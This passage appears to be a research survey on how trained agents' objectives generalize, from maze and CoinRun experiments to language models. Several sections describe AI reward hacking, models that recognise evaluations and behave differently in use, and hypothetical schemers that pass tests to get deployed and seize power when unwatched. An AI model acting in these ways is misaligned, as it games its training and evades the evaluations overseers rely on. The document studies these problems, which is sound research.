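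The results assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of each decision in the training environment. This is plausible for an agent that learned there by trial and error. The agent is "weakly predictable" in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it would be suboptimal under every world model that fits the data. It is "strongly predictable" if only one decision remains.

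The main example is a medical agent that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but neither the agent nor the observer can see a patient's type.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | No | Yes |
| 2 | Poor | No | Yes |
| 3 | Poor | Yes | No |
| 4 | Good | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Poor | No | No |

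Treatment B cures 60% of patients and A cures 40%, so the agent chooses B. Suppose a second drug gives everyone good blood pressure. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. B cures both, and A cures only type 4. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good, so a grounded agent could believe anything about how they would respond.

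According to the agent's model, B could therefore cure from 40% to 100% of patients on the second drug, and A could cure from 20% to 80%. In the model least favourable to B, B's advantage over A is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the model least favourable to A, A's advantage over B is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out one treatment only if the other's advantage were above 0 even in the worst case. Both worst-case advantages are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

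Bellot and colleagues give two complete models that agree on all the training data. In one, B would cure 80% of patients on the second drug and A would cure 20%. In the other, B would cure 40% and A would cure 80%. An agent with the first model would prescribe B and one with the second would prescribe A, although both want to cure patients and have correct beliefs about everything that happened in training.

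Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when someone fixes a variable Z at a value z. If utility Y is either 0 or 1 and the agent has no further information about the patient, the condition for ruling out d∗ in favour of d simplifies to

P(Z = z, Y = 1 | d) + P(Z = z, Y = 0 | d∗) − 1 > 0.

The first term is the share of patients who already had Z = z and recovered with d, and the second is the share who already had it and did not recover with d∗. For B against A, this gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, as before. The condition is both necessary and sufficient. Whenever it fails, d is better in one world model that fits the data, and d∗ is better in another.

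Because only 40% of patients were in the relevant group, no treatment results could have met the condition. Even if B had cured all of them and A none, the sum would have been 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. If 90% of patients had already had good blood pressure, and B had cured all of these while A cured half, the sum would have been 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, and the observer could have ruled out A. So an observer can predict decisions in a new situation if similar circumstances were common enough in training and the results there were clear enough.

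The bounds become tighter if the agent is also grounded in environments where someone has already fixed some of the variables (Theorem 2). They loosen to −0.55 and −0.88 if the agent's beliefs about training are only approximately right, with errors of up to 0.1 in total variation distance. If the agent learns that something has changed about blood pressure, but not what, Theorem 3 gives a bound of −1 for every pair of decisions. This is the lowest possible value, so the training data do not rule anything out.

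### When both the goal and the beliefs are unknown

The observer can prove less if the agent has learned a proxy for the intended utility. If the agent's measure of success registers a recovery in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers, the bounds in the medical example fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If no relation between the agent's measure and actual recovery is known, they fall to −1.

If the observer does know the goal, a wide enough range of tests can reveal the beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates Richens and Everitt's theorem on this, again with an agent that chooses between treatments. A hidden condition determines which treatment works, and the experimenter sets the probability of the condition and tells the agent that probability. Suppose one treatment works only if the condition is present, while the agent knows that the other cures 60% of patients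 whether or not they have the condition. If the agent switches to the first treatment when the probability passes 0.75, it must think that this treatment cures 80% of patients with the condition, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Repeating this for other variables recovers the agent's whole causal model of whatever affects its utility.

The calculation depends on the agent valuing only cures. If it also cared about the price of the treatments, the same switching point would imply a different belief. As Levine notes, behaviour therefore cannot reveal both the agent's goal and its model without further assumptions.

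The method also needs an agent that performs well in all the tests. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that no imperfect agent of a standard kind can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit on arbitrarily long sequences of goals. The paper therefore certifies an agent's model one transition at a time. If the agent handles a transition perfectly in goals up to nine steps deep, its choices reveal the probability it assigns to that transition, which must be within 0.05 of the true value. The agent's policy does not identify an accurate model of transitions that it handles badly.

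How to correct an agent depends on whether its belief or its goal is wrong. If the medical agent prescribes A because it wrongly expects B to fail, showing it the results for patients on B should change its choice. Pointing out the bug to an evaluation simulator would not change its answer if it still expected the engineer to miss the bug. New information can therefore help distinguish the two explanations, provided the agent does not treat the test as a special situation.

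### Agents that can recognise a test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), also listed as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, studies agents that receive some signal about whether they are being evaluated. The signal could be the wording of a prompt or the kind of question testers tend to ask. The agent doesn't need to understand what the signal means, but its behaviour must depend on it.

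Theorem 1 of that paper assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of interactions, that the possible agents include some whose behaviour depends on the signal, and that two of the possible agents behave identically throughout the evaluation but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test within that evaluation can tell those two agents apart. Seeing the rewards might not help either, since both agents would earn the same ones.

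The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. Agents that behave identically in a test produce identical data. The third assumption is more plausible if an agent can recognise tests, because the agent could then behave differently in use, even on a task that testers have tried many times.

A simulation in the same paper shows how large the difference can be. Agents cross a grid with deadly lava tiles. Guardrails mark the bridge in every evaluation layout but in only half of the layouts used afterwards. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 evaluation episodes, both failed less than 0.01% of the time. Afterwards, the cautious agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other failed 48% of the time. Santos-Grueiro wrote these agents by hand, so the figures show what an evaluation can miss but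 not what training tends to produce. The guardrails play the same role as the coin's fixed position in the corridors, and evaluation layouts without guardrails would have exposed the difference between the two agents.

Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. On new prompts, it printed the intended label every time with the original instructions, but in only 15.9% of 2,880 trials when the instructions were reworded. So a language model can learn to switch its behaviour this way through ordinary training methods, although this model was trained to do so deliberately and depended heavily on the exact wording.

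An evaluator can limit the problem by making tests hard to recognise. If an agent's observations carry I nats of information about whether it is being evaluated or used, its probability of taking any given action differs between the two by at most √(2I). The difference is at most 0.1 if I is 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits), and zero if I is 0. The observations include the tasks themselves, so keeping I small requires tests that closely resemble real use.

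Reporting a single average also hides the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) compares a model that behaves well in every test and never in use with one that behaves well half the time in both. Both models score 50% when test-like and deployment-like situations are weighted equally. Separate scores for the two kinds of situation would distinguish the models, if the evaluator could create situations that the model treats as real use.

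Tests can also miss a problem because the relevant inputs are rare. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large this effect can be. Suppose a model fails on a kind of input that makes up one in 10,000 test cases but half of the cases in use. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 random tests include no such input. From those tests, no method of estimating the failure rate in use can guarantee an average error below about 11 percentage points. The evaluator would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such input. Unlike Lemma 1, this result gives probabilities, but calculating them requires both frequencies, and the evaluator often does not know the frequency in use.

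### What the trainer and the observer cannot know

Once training has produced a particular agent, the trainer has to find out how it will behave in new situations much as an observer would, because the record of rewards covers only situations from training.

An observer who sees only behaviour is worse off even in familiar situations. Once the dynamics change, the reward functions that remain possible may make almost any behaviour optimal, by Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 4.2. Giving the observer the utility values, as Bellot and colleagues do, determines the rewards in the training data but not the agent's beliefs about patients on the second drug.

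Trainers also have trouble telling an agent's goal from its beliefs. Friedl and colleagues can ignore this problem because the agent in their proof has accurate beliefs, but a real agent that does badly in a new situation may have the wrong goal, wrong beliefs or both. Perfect rewards in training rule out only the combinations of goal and beliefs that would have led to worse behaviour during training.

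The trainer's remaining advantage is that it can change the agent. An observer who suspects that the agent is heading for the end of the corridor can test this by waiting for a level with the coin on the left, or by arranging one if that is allowed. The trainer can add such levels to training, so that an agent with the wrong goal earns less reward and the updates change it. But this works only for differences that the trainer has thought of or an automatic search can find, and only where the trainer can tell which behaviour to reward.

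## What decides between objectives that fit the same rewards

When several objectives earn the same reward throughout training, something other than the reward determines which one the agent learns. The lemma from Friedl and colleagues does not identify this factor, because it assumes a training process that could output any of the candidates. Real learning algorithms have an inductive bias, which makes them more likely to reach some solutions than others that fit the data equally well. The bias depends on the network's architecture, how it receives observations, its initial parameters and the order of its training tasks.

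### The corridor example, solved

In a simple version of the corridor example, we can calculate which objective the agent learns. Suppose the agent gives each cell a score, w_coin·x_coin + w_end·x_end, and heads for the cell with the highest score. The feature x_coin is 1 in the coin's cell, x_end is 2 in the last cell, and both are 0 elsewhere. We make x_end larger because, say, the wall at the end takes up more of the picture. The agent learns the two weights by predicting the reward for entering each cell.

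In every training level the coin is in the last cell, and entering it earns 1, so the weights have to satisfy

w_coin + 2·w_end = 1.

All other cells score 0 whatever the weights are, which is also correct. One equation can't determine two weights. Both (1, 0), which amounts to "reach the coin", and (0, 0.5), which amounts to "reach the end", fit the rewards, and so does every weighted average of the two.

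Gradient descent on the squared error still leads to one pair. It changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so every update changes w_end twice as much as w_coin. If both weights start at 0, they keep the form (t, 2t) and fit the rewards when t + 4t = 1, which gives (0.2, 0.4). A coin on its own then scores 0.2, and the end on its own scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. An agent that starts halfway between the coin and the end therefore goes to the end.

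The end gets four times as much credit as the coin, although its feature is only twice as large, because a larger feature makes its weight grow faster and also makes each unit of weight add more to the score. If the coin's feature also had size 2, the coin and the end would each score 0.5. Changing how the agent sees the corridor can therefore change its objective without changing any reward.

The starting weights matter just as much. A learner that starts at (1, 0) or (0, 0.5) already predicts every training reward correctly, so its error and gradient are zero and its weights never change.

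| Starting weights | Final weights | Score of the coin alone | Score of the end alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The first three learners get identical rewards but end up with three different objectives. The learner in the last row initially values the coin at 0.5, so training only has to add the remaining 0.5, which it divides between coin and end in the usual one-to-four ratio.

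In this linear case, a single level with the coin and the end apart is enough to determine the weights. A coin on its own has features (1, 0) and gives a reward of 1, so w_coin must be 1, and the original equation then makes w_end 0. Gradient descent reaches this solution from any starting weights, but it may take a long time. If 2% of the training examples show a coin on its own, the error on ordinary levels shrinks about 300 times as fast as the error in how the learner divides credit between the coin and the end. If one example in 10,000 does, it shrinks over 60,000 times as fast. A trainer who stops when the rewards look good could therefore still get an agent whose objective is mostly to reach the end.

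### What an agent learns from its early mistakes

An agent trained with policy gradients collects its own training data, whereas the learner in this example has a fixed set. Early in training, the agent's mistakes take it to states it later avoids. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, analyse how visiting those states affects the agent's behaviour from starting states not used in training.

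They study a standard problem in control theory. The state x is a list of D numbers, such as the positions and speeds of a machine's parts. At each step the state becomes Ax + Bu, where u = Kx is the control that the agent applies. The matrices A and B describe the system, and the agent learns the matrix K, which starts at zero. The cost, a negative reward, is the sum of the squared sizes of the states over H steps, so the best controller brings the state to zero immediately. If the starting states used in training don't cover every direction, infinitely many controllers achieve the lowest possible training cost. These controllers all apply the same controls from those starting states but can do anything in the remaining directions.

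The controller starts out doing nothing, and their Proposition 1 shows that training doesn't change this in any direction at right angles to every state visited. Each update is a combination of visited states, so it can't affect the response in those directions. In some systems this prevents any useful generalization. For example, if the state stays where it is when uncontrolled, an agent trained from one starting state only ever sees multiples of that state.

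Proposition 2 covers a system that forces the agent to explore. Without control, the system moves from direction 1 to direction 2 and so on up to D, and then back to 1. The agent trains only from direction 1, with H a multiple of D. With a suitable step size, policy gradient finds a controller with the lowest training cost. Its error from the other directions is at most

4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

times the error of a controller that does nothing there. For D = 2, this is 0.25 when H = 2 and about 0.028 when H = 10.

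We can check the case D = 2 by hand. The untrained agent alternates between the two directions. A correction at one step reduces the penalty at all later steps, so the update weights each visit by the number of steps remaining. With H = 2, the agent visits direction 1 with two steps left and direction 2 with one step left. An update that fully corrects direction 1 corrects half the error in direction 2, and squaring the remaining half gives 0.25. With H = 10, the weights total 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30 for direction 1 and 9 + 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 25 for direction 2. The update corrects 25/30 of the error in direction 2, and squaring the remaining sixth gives 0.028.

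After this one update, the agent goes straight to zero from its training start and never visits direction 2 again. Its ability to handle direction 2 comes from what happened before it became competent, so someone who watched only the finished agent in training would see no sign of that ability.

This bias differs from the one in the corridor example. For linear predictors that start at zero, gradient descent finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the data. That sum is 0.2 for (0.2, 0.4), compared with 1 for (1, 0) and 0.25 for (0, 0.5). Razin and colleagues prove that, of the controllers with the lowest training cost, the smallest does nothing in unseen directions. Policy gradient finds a larger one. With D = 2 and H = 2, its sum of squares is 1.25 instead of 1, and the extra 0.25 comes from the control that the agent learned in direction 2. Results about inductive bias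 in ordinary supervised learning therefore may not hold for reinforcement learning.

They prove that, for systems drawn at random, even the first update improves behaviour from unseen starts on average, although the proof requires extremely small steps. They also trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum and fly a simulated quadcopter. Both systems fall at first, which gave the networks experience of lower positions. The networks later recovered almost perfectly from lower starting positions not used in training. But the researchers could also train controllers that did well from the training starts and badly from the lower ones, so success from the training starts does not guarantee this recovery.

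In all of these problems one cost function applies everywhere, so the results concern whether an agent stays competent, not which of two goals it pursues. Exploration also can't distinguish between two goals that coincide in every training level, as they do in the corridors.

### CoinRun

The best-known experiment on which goal a neural network learns when several fit the same rewards uses CoinRun, the game on which the corridor is based. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This behaviour also fit a goal like "reach the tall wall", because the wall always stood next to the coin in training, but further tests supported "move right".

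To see whether the coin influenced the trained agents, the researchers estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the visible coin less often than that, so the coin seems to have kept some of its value, as it did in the corridor example, where it scored 0.2.

Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it in testing, and doing so in more levels strengthened the effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, although it had never seen one on the left.

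A little variety in the training levels is not always enough to rule out the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. Letting the cheese appear in a region around the corner helped, but agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that levels that distinguish two goals can also be too rare to rule out the wrong one. This is one reason to choose training levels by regret instead of at random.

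Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or come up more often. In another of their mazes, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was useful. When the ratio was reversed, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their rewards.

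They also found that one agent can contain more than one proxy. In CoinRun, the part that chooses actions had learned to move right, while the critic, trained on the same rewards, had learned to associate reward with a location.

### Simple policies first

A preference for simple solutions could explain why "move right" beats "reach the coin". Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, make this idea precise for an idealised learner, which spreads its belief over all possible parameters and updates it after every episode. After n episodes, the learner favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

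n·G + λ log n.

G is the policy's regret, or how far its return falls short of the best possible return. λ measures complexity and is low if many nearby parameter settings do almost equally well.

If two policies have the same regret in training, the first term is the same for both, so the simpler one wins however long training lasts. If the more complex policy has lower regret, it eventually wins. The switch comes when n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in G. For example, if the two values of λ differ by 10, the switch comes after about 9,000 episodes when the regrets differ by 0.01, and after about 117,000 when they differ by 0.001.

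They tested this in a grid where a mouse looks for cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random place in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random. Next it learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and only later to go directly to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change, while the estimated λ rose. In the middle stage the mouse behaved much as if it wanted to reach the corner, even though the cheese was placed at random in most episodes.

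The theorem is about the idealised learner, and nobody has proved how closely gradient descent matches that learner. The theorem also doesn't identify which goals are simple. λ depends on the network, and a goal that looks simple to people may not be simple for a network whose input is pixels.

### Colour, shape and random seeds

People can easily misread such a preference. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then let them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

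Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. One problem with the original test was that the agents saw a shrunken picture, in which lines disappeared about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects and used small mazes so that this did not happen. Most of the 100 new agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

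The way the agents receive colours seems to explain this. They receive separate red, green and blue images, and yellow appears in both the red and the green one. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either image, and the rewards don't favour one over the other. An agent that relies on the green image can't see a red line properly, so it goes to the gem regardless of any preference between the two shapes. On black backgrounds, where the effect is easiest to see, the agents split roughly evenly between choosing a red line and choosing a green one.

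The agents in each of these groups had the same architecture, algorithm and type of task, and differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and particular training levels. In a further group of 512 agents trained to find a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent. A trainer who knew the procedure perfectly could have predicted how common each preference would be, but not which preference a given agent would have.

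### Predicting an agent's preferences from its training

The most systematic attempt so far to predict an agent's behaviour from its training history is Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their agents move through randomly generated mazes of 8 × 8 cells, which they see as images. An agent earns 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Each goal is black, red or blue and has the shape of a cross, plus, diamond or ring. If the goal is always a red cross, the rewards fit "go to crosses", "go to red things" and "go to any object" equally well.

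The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals. They then trained eight copies of each agent further, one for each of eight red or black goals, making 96 more agents and 108 in total. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps. For testing, they added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

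These agents had never had to choose between two goals, so their choices could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like the ratings of chess players, where a larger difference in scores means a more predictable choice. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agents' choices in the rest. Across 298 agents, including others trained with a worthless second object in the maze, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. So it is reasonable to describe most of these agents as having an objective. The scoring method is also based on the assumption that agents choose much as softmax-rational agents do, so its accuracy gives some support to that assumption, which is common in inverse reinforcement learning.

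Shape generally mattered more than colour, but the outcome depended on which features competed. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, whereas one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black.

Early goals also had lasting effects. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds long after they had stopped earning reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to prefer that feature more strongly and developed a weaker preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more and crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the two goals could therefore make a large difference when they shared a feature, but it mattered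 little when they didn't.

### A model of how preferences form

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young simulate training with a very small model, which they call latent policy gradients. In this model, an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. For each stage of an agent's training, they adjust these values by gradient ascent, as if training a tiny agent to choose the goal over doing nothing.

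If a stage lasts long enough, the value of its goal g rises to a fixed target, and the value of every other object or feature o changes by

(target − old value of g) × k(o, g) / k(g, g).

Here k measures how similarly the network treats two things, and Brown and Young estimate it from the data. The corridor example follows the same rule, with k(coin, goal) = 1, k(end, goal) = 4 and k(goal, goal) = 5. The agent learns only from the gap between the goal's current value and the target, so an agent that already values the goal learns little about the goal's other features.

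Their estimates for red and for crosses are 4.516 and 8.882, with a similarity of −0.414 between the two. For a red cross, k(g, g) is 4.516 + 8.882 − 2 × 0.414 = 12.57. Red accounts for (4.516 − 0.414)/12.57, or about 33%, of the target value, and crosses account for 67%. If all values start at 0, the target is 1 and each stage runs until the values settle, the same calculation gives the following values for different training histories.

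| Training goals | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

These numbers reproduce the main findings. After training on the red diamond, training on the red cross raises the value of crosses to only 0.25 instead of 0.67, because red already provides part of the target value. Diamonds keep nearly all of their value. Reversing the order more than doubles the final value of crosses.

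Brown and Young tested the full model by comparing its predictions for all 298 agents with those of simpler alternatives. The error in the table is the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is 0 for perfect predictions.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Guess that all outcomes are equally likely | 0.368 |
| Use only the last stage of training | 0.204 |
| Use all stages but ignore their order | 0.153 |
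| Full model | 0.151 |
| Fit a separate score to every object for every agent | 0.092 |

The last method does as well as any scores of this kind could, but it uses the agents' test behaviour and needs 7,152 numbers. The full model uses only the agents' training histories and 57 numbers for all the agents together, and it covers almost 80% of the distance between guessing and this limit. It did about equally well on histories that Brown and Young had left out when fitting it. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was still only 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

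The model picked the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% under a measure that ignores how often the agent reaches neither object. Information about which goals an agent had trained on helped a great deal, but information about their order added little on average. Order still matters in some cases, such as the red cross and the red diamond.

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, so they can't show how much preferences vary between random seeds. Their many similar histories partly make up for this, but the results from Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that some of the remaining error may be due to chance. All the agents had the same kind of network and were trained with the same algorithm in the same kind of maze. Even the finding that shape matters more than colour may be specific to this set-up, since Langosco and colleagues saw the opposite, though it agrees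 with earlier work on image-recognition networks.

### From mazes to language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a similar ambiguity for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions where option A was always correct, then trained ten small and medium-sized models on them with GRPO. Solving the problem and simply choosing A therefore earned the same reward. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

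Many models trained on questions where the correct answer was always A learned to choose A. On new questions with shuffled options, Llama 3.1-8B got 82% right after ordinary training. After training with A always correct, it got 31% right and chose A 94% of the time. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems. Size alone does not explain the difference, and the results also varied with the random seed. The training began with a stage in which models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, which may have made choosing A easier to learn.

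Some models could still do the mathematics. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reasoned to the right answer and then chose a wrong option on 66% of the questions, as judged by another language model. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, found this on 19%. By either measure, the model could still solve problems, but its choice of answer no longer depended on the solution, much as the CoinRun agents could still dodge obstacles on the way to the wrong place.

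As in the mazes, the effects of early training could persist. Mishra and colleagues gave the models another 200 training steps with shuffled options. Some recovered almost completely, but in two of its three training runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still chose A about 84% of the time on questions from other subjects. This test had only 50 questions, so the exact figure is uncertain.

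Other evidence comes from fine-tuning on examples instead of rewards. Language models that learn to give harmful answers in one narrow area often start to behave badly in unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to give harmful answers only in the narrow area, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient. An online post with almost the same title, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes using an extra penalty to keep a model at the narrow solution. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the model went back to the general one.

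This looks like a regular bias, but in a survey registered before the results were known, experts failed to predict that narrow training would have such broad effects. Measurements on the model itself may predict them better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activations before fine-tuning could predict how well-aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. None of the learning schedules they tried led to a clearly better-aligned model with a similar training loss. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Its experiments at first suggested that a few good examples could quickly undo the misalignment, but this turned out to depend largely on the lengths of the responses in the training data.

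The biases therefore seem predictable if someone can train many similar agents and already knows which features matter. Brown and Young had hundreds of agents, and they could build into their model the fact that every object had a colour and a shape. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a large language model, and even the wording of training prompts can affect how such a model generalizes. Training hundreds of copies of the largest models would also cost too much.

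Large models also start reinforcement learning with far more knowledge than a maze agent. In the corridor example, a learner that already valued the coin kept the right goal even though the rewards never favoured the coin over the end of the corridor. A language model that understands what its trainers want might start close to the intended goal. But it might instead start close to another goal that fits the rewards equally well, and training would then leave that goal in place.

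## Different motives that earn the same reward throughout training

The maze agents that preferred red objects or crosses knew nothing about their trainers. Large language models learn about reinforcement learning, graders and software releases before their own reinforcement learning starts, so some of their motives may concern the training process. A model that writes code may want the code to work, or it may want whatever the grader rewards, or it may want developers to release it so that it can pursue some other goal later. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that wants to satisfy the grader acts exactly like one that wants to do the task.

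### The behavioral selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen (2025) offers a way to work out which motives training can favour. In this model, an agent's behaviour comes from many patterns of computation, and training strengthens the patterns that lead to actions that score well. A motive for X is a pattern that makes the agent favour actions it expects to lead to X. The term describes how the agent chooses, and does not imply that part of the network stores a goal. A motive is "fit" if the actions it leads to in training give it influence over the agent's behaviour in deployment.

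Mallen draws these causes and effects as a graph. For a coding agent, the simplest version is a chain:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → later outcomes, such as long-term power

To judge a motive for X, one finds X in the graph and asks whether an agent that pursues X competently will also increase the motive's influence in deployment. Three families of motive do this as well as possible:

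- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment, or something that comes just before it in the chain. Reward-seekers, which want reward, are the best-known example.
- Schemers want something that comes after deployment, such as long-term power, and earn reward as a means to it.
- Optimal kludges are mixtures of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour. Each drive may be active only in some contexts.

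The motive that the trainer intended often earns less reward than these others. Suppose the reward is the share of tests passed, each task has four tests, and in 10% of tasks one test is wrong. A model that always writes correct code averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.975. A reward-seeker, a schemer, and a kludge of "write correct code" and "make every test pass" all add a special case to pass the wrong test, so each averages 1. Training therefore reinforces any of these three slightly more than the intended motive, but reinforces all three equally. Once an agent earns full reward on every attempt, all its advantages are 0 and the policy gradient leaves it unchanged, whatever its motive.

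Whether training strengthens a motive connected with reward can depend on what the agent is able to do. For example, an agent might want a high number in the log files that record its rewards. If it can edit those files without affecting the rewards used for training, it will do so, and training won't strengthen the motive. If it can't, its best option is to pass the tests it is rewarded for passing, and training will strengthen the motive.

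Mallen loosely compares this to Bayesian inference, with fitness as the evidence. If other considerations make a reward-seeker three times as likely as a schemer, and both are maximally fit, the odds are still three to one after a million episodes.

### What might favour one motive over another

Those other considerations, which Mallen calls implicit priors, favour different motives. A reward-seeker or a schemer pursues the same goal in every context, so each new training environment can strengthen the same pattern, while a kludge may need a new drive. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one drive for each may be enough. Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes schemers more likely if one simply counts the possibilities. But a schemer has to reason from its goal to the need for reward. This reasoning takes time and never changes what the agent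 does in training, so the agent may lose it and end up seeking reward for its own sake.

The intended motive may also survive. Present models often finish training without trying many of the hacks that would have raised their reward, so their behaviour stays close to the starting model's. In the example above, a model that never tries to special-case a wrong test never earns the extra 0.025. Nobody has measured how much each of these considerations matters, so the theoretical model gives a list of candidate motives more than a forecast.

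Developers also select among models by testing them before release. One proposal is an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from January 2026, explains why models with different motives should then behave differently. The table lists the behaviour expected of idealised agents.

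| Situation | Reward-seeker | Schemer | Optimal kludge | Intended motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task with correct tests | Writes correct code | Writes correct code | Writes correct code | Writes correct code |
| Training task with a wrong test | Special-cases it | Special-cases it | Special-cases it | Writes correct code |
| Honest test | Takes the reward | Probably declines, to get deployed | Depends on the drives | Declines |
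| Unwatched chance to gain lasting power | Probably acts as if in training | Takes it if success looks likely | Depends on the drives | Declines |

Honest tests could expose a reward-seeker, but a schemer passes them for the same reason it does well in training. Developers who discard every model that fails may therefore end up with either a model that has the intended motive or a schemer. A model may also doubt that the offer made in a test is honest, and training directly against failures could teach it to doubt all such offers.

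The behavioral selection model leaves out factors that could matter more than anything in the graph. If developers catch and penalise a crude hack early, the agent may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward, so the result depends on the path training took. In a comment on Mallen's essay, a moderator adds that powerful AIs may change their motives by reflecting on them, which selection on behaviour does not capture. Mallen also acknowledges that the definition of a motive, like Hubinger and colleagues' behavioural objective, is broad enough to fit any behaviour. The model makes predictions only when limited to fairly simple motives.

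### Does reward become the objective?

Textbooks often describe a reinforcement learner as an agent that tries to maximise reward. Since 2022, the researcher Alex Turner and others have argued that "reward is not the optimization target". On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens the circuits for recognising trash and reaching for it, and the robot need not have any concept of reward. Supporters often compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left many copies, but people don't generally try to have as many children as they can.

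This is a good reply to anyone who thinks reward-seeking follows from the definition of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. If binning trash always earns reward, training equally favours wanting trash in the bin and wanting reward, and which is more likely again depends on the priors.

One argument against expecting reward-seeking is that training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the agent already has some. A robot that starts from random parameters has none, but a language model may have them from the beginning. Training could then strengthen the habit of considering what the grader will accept, in every environment where this helps. Redwood Research argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is simple and needs no reasoning about distant goals, but that the same is true of similar motives. One such motive is caring only about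 the return from the current action. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode and there is no discounting, that return equals the reward for the whole episode, so training can't separate these two motives either.

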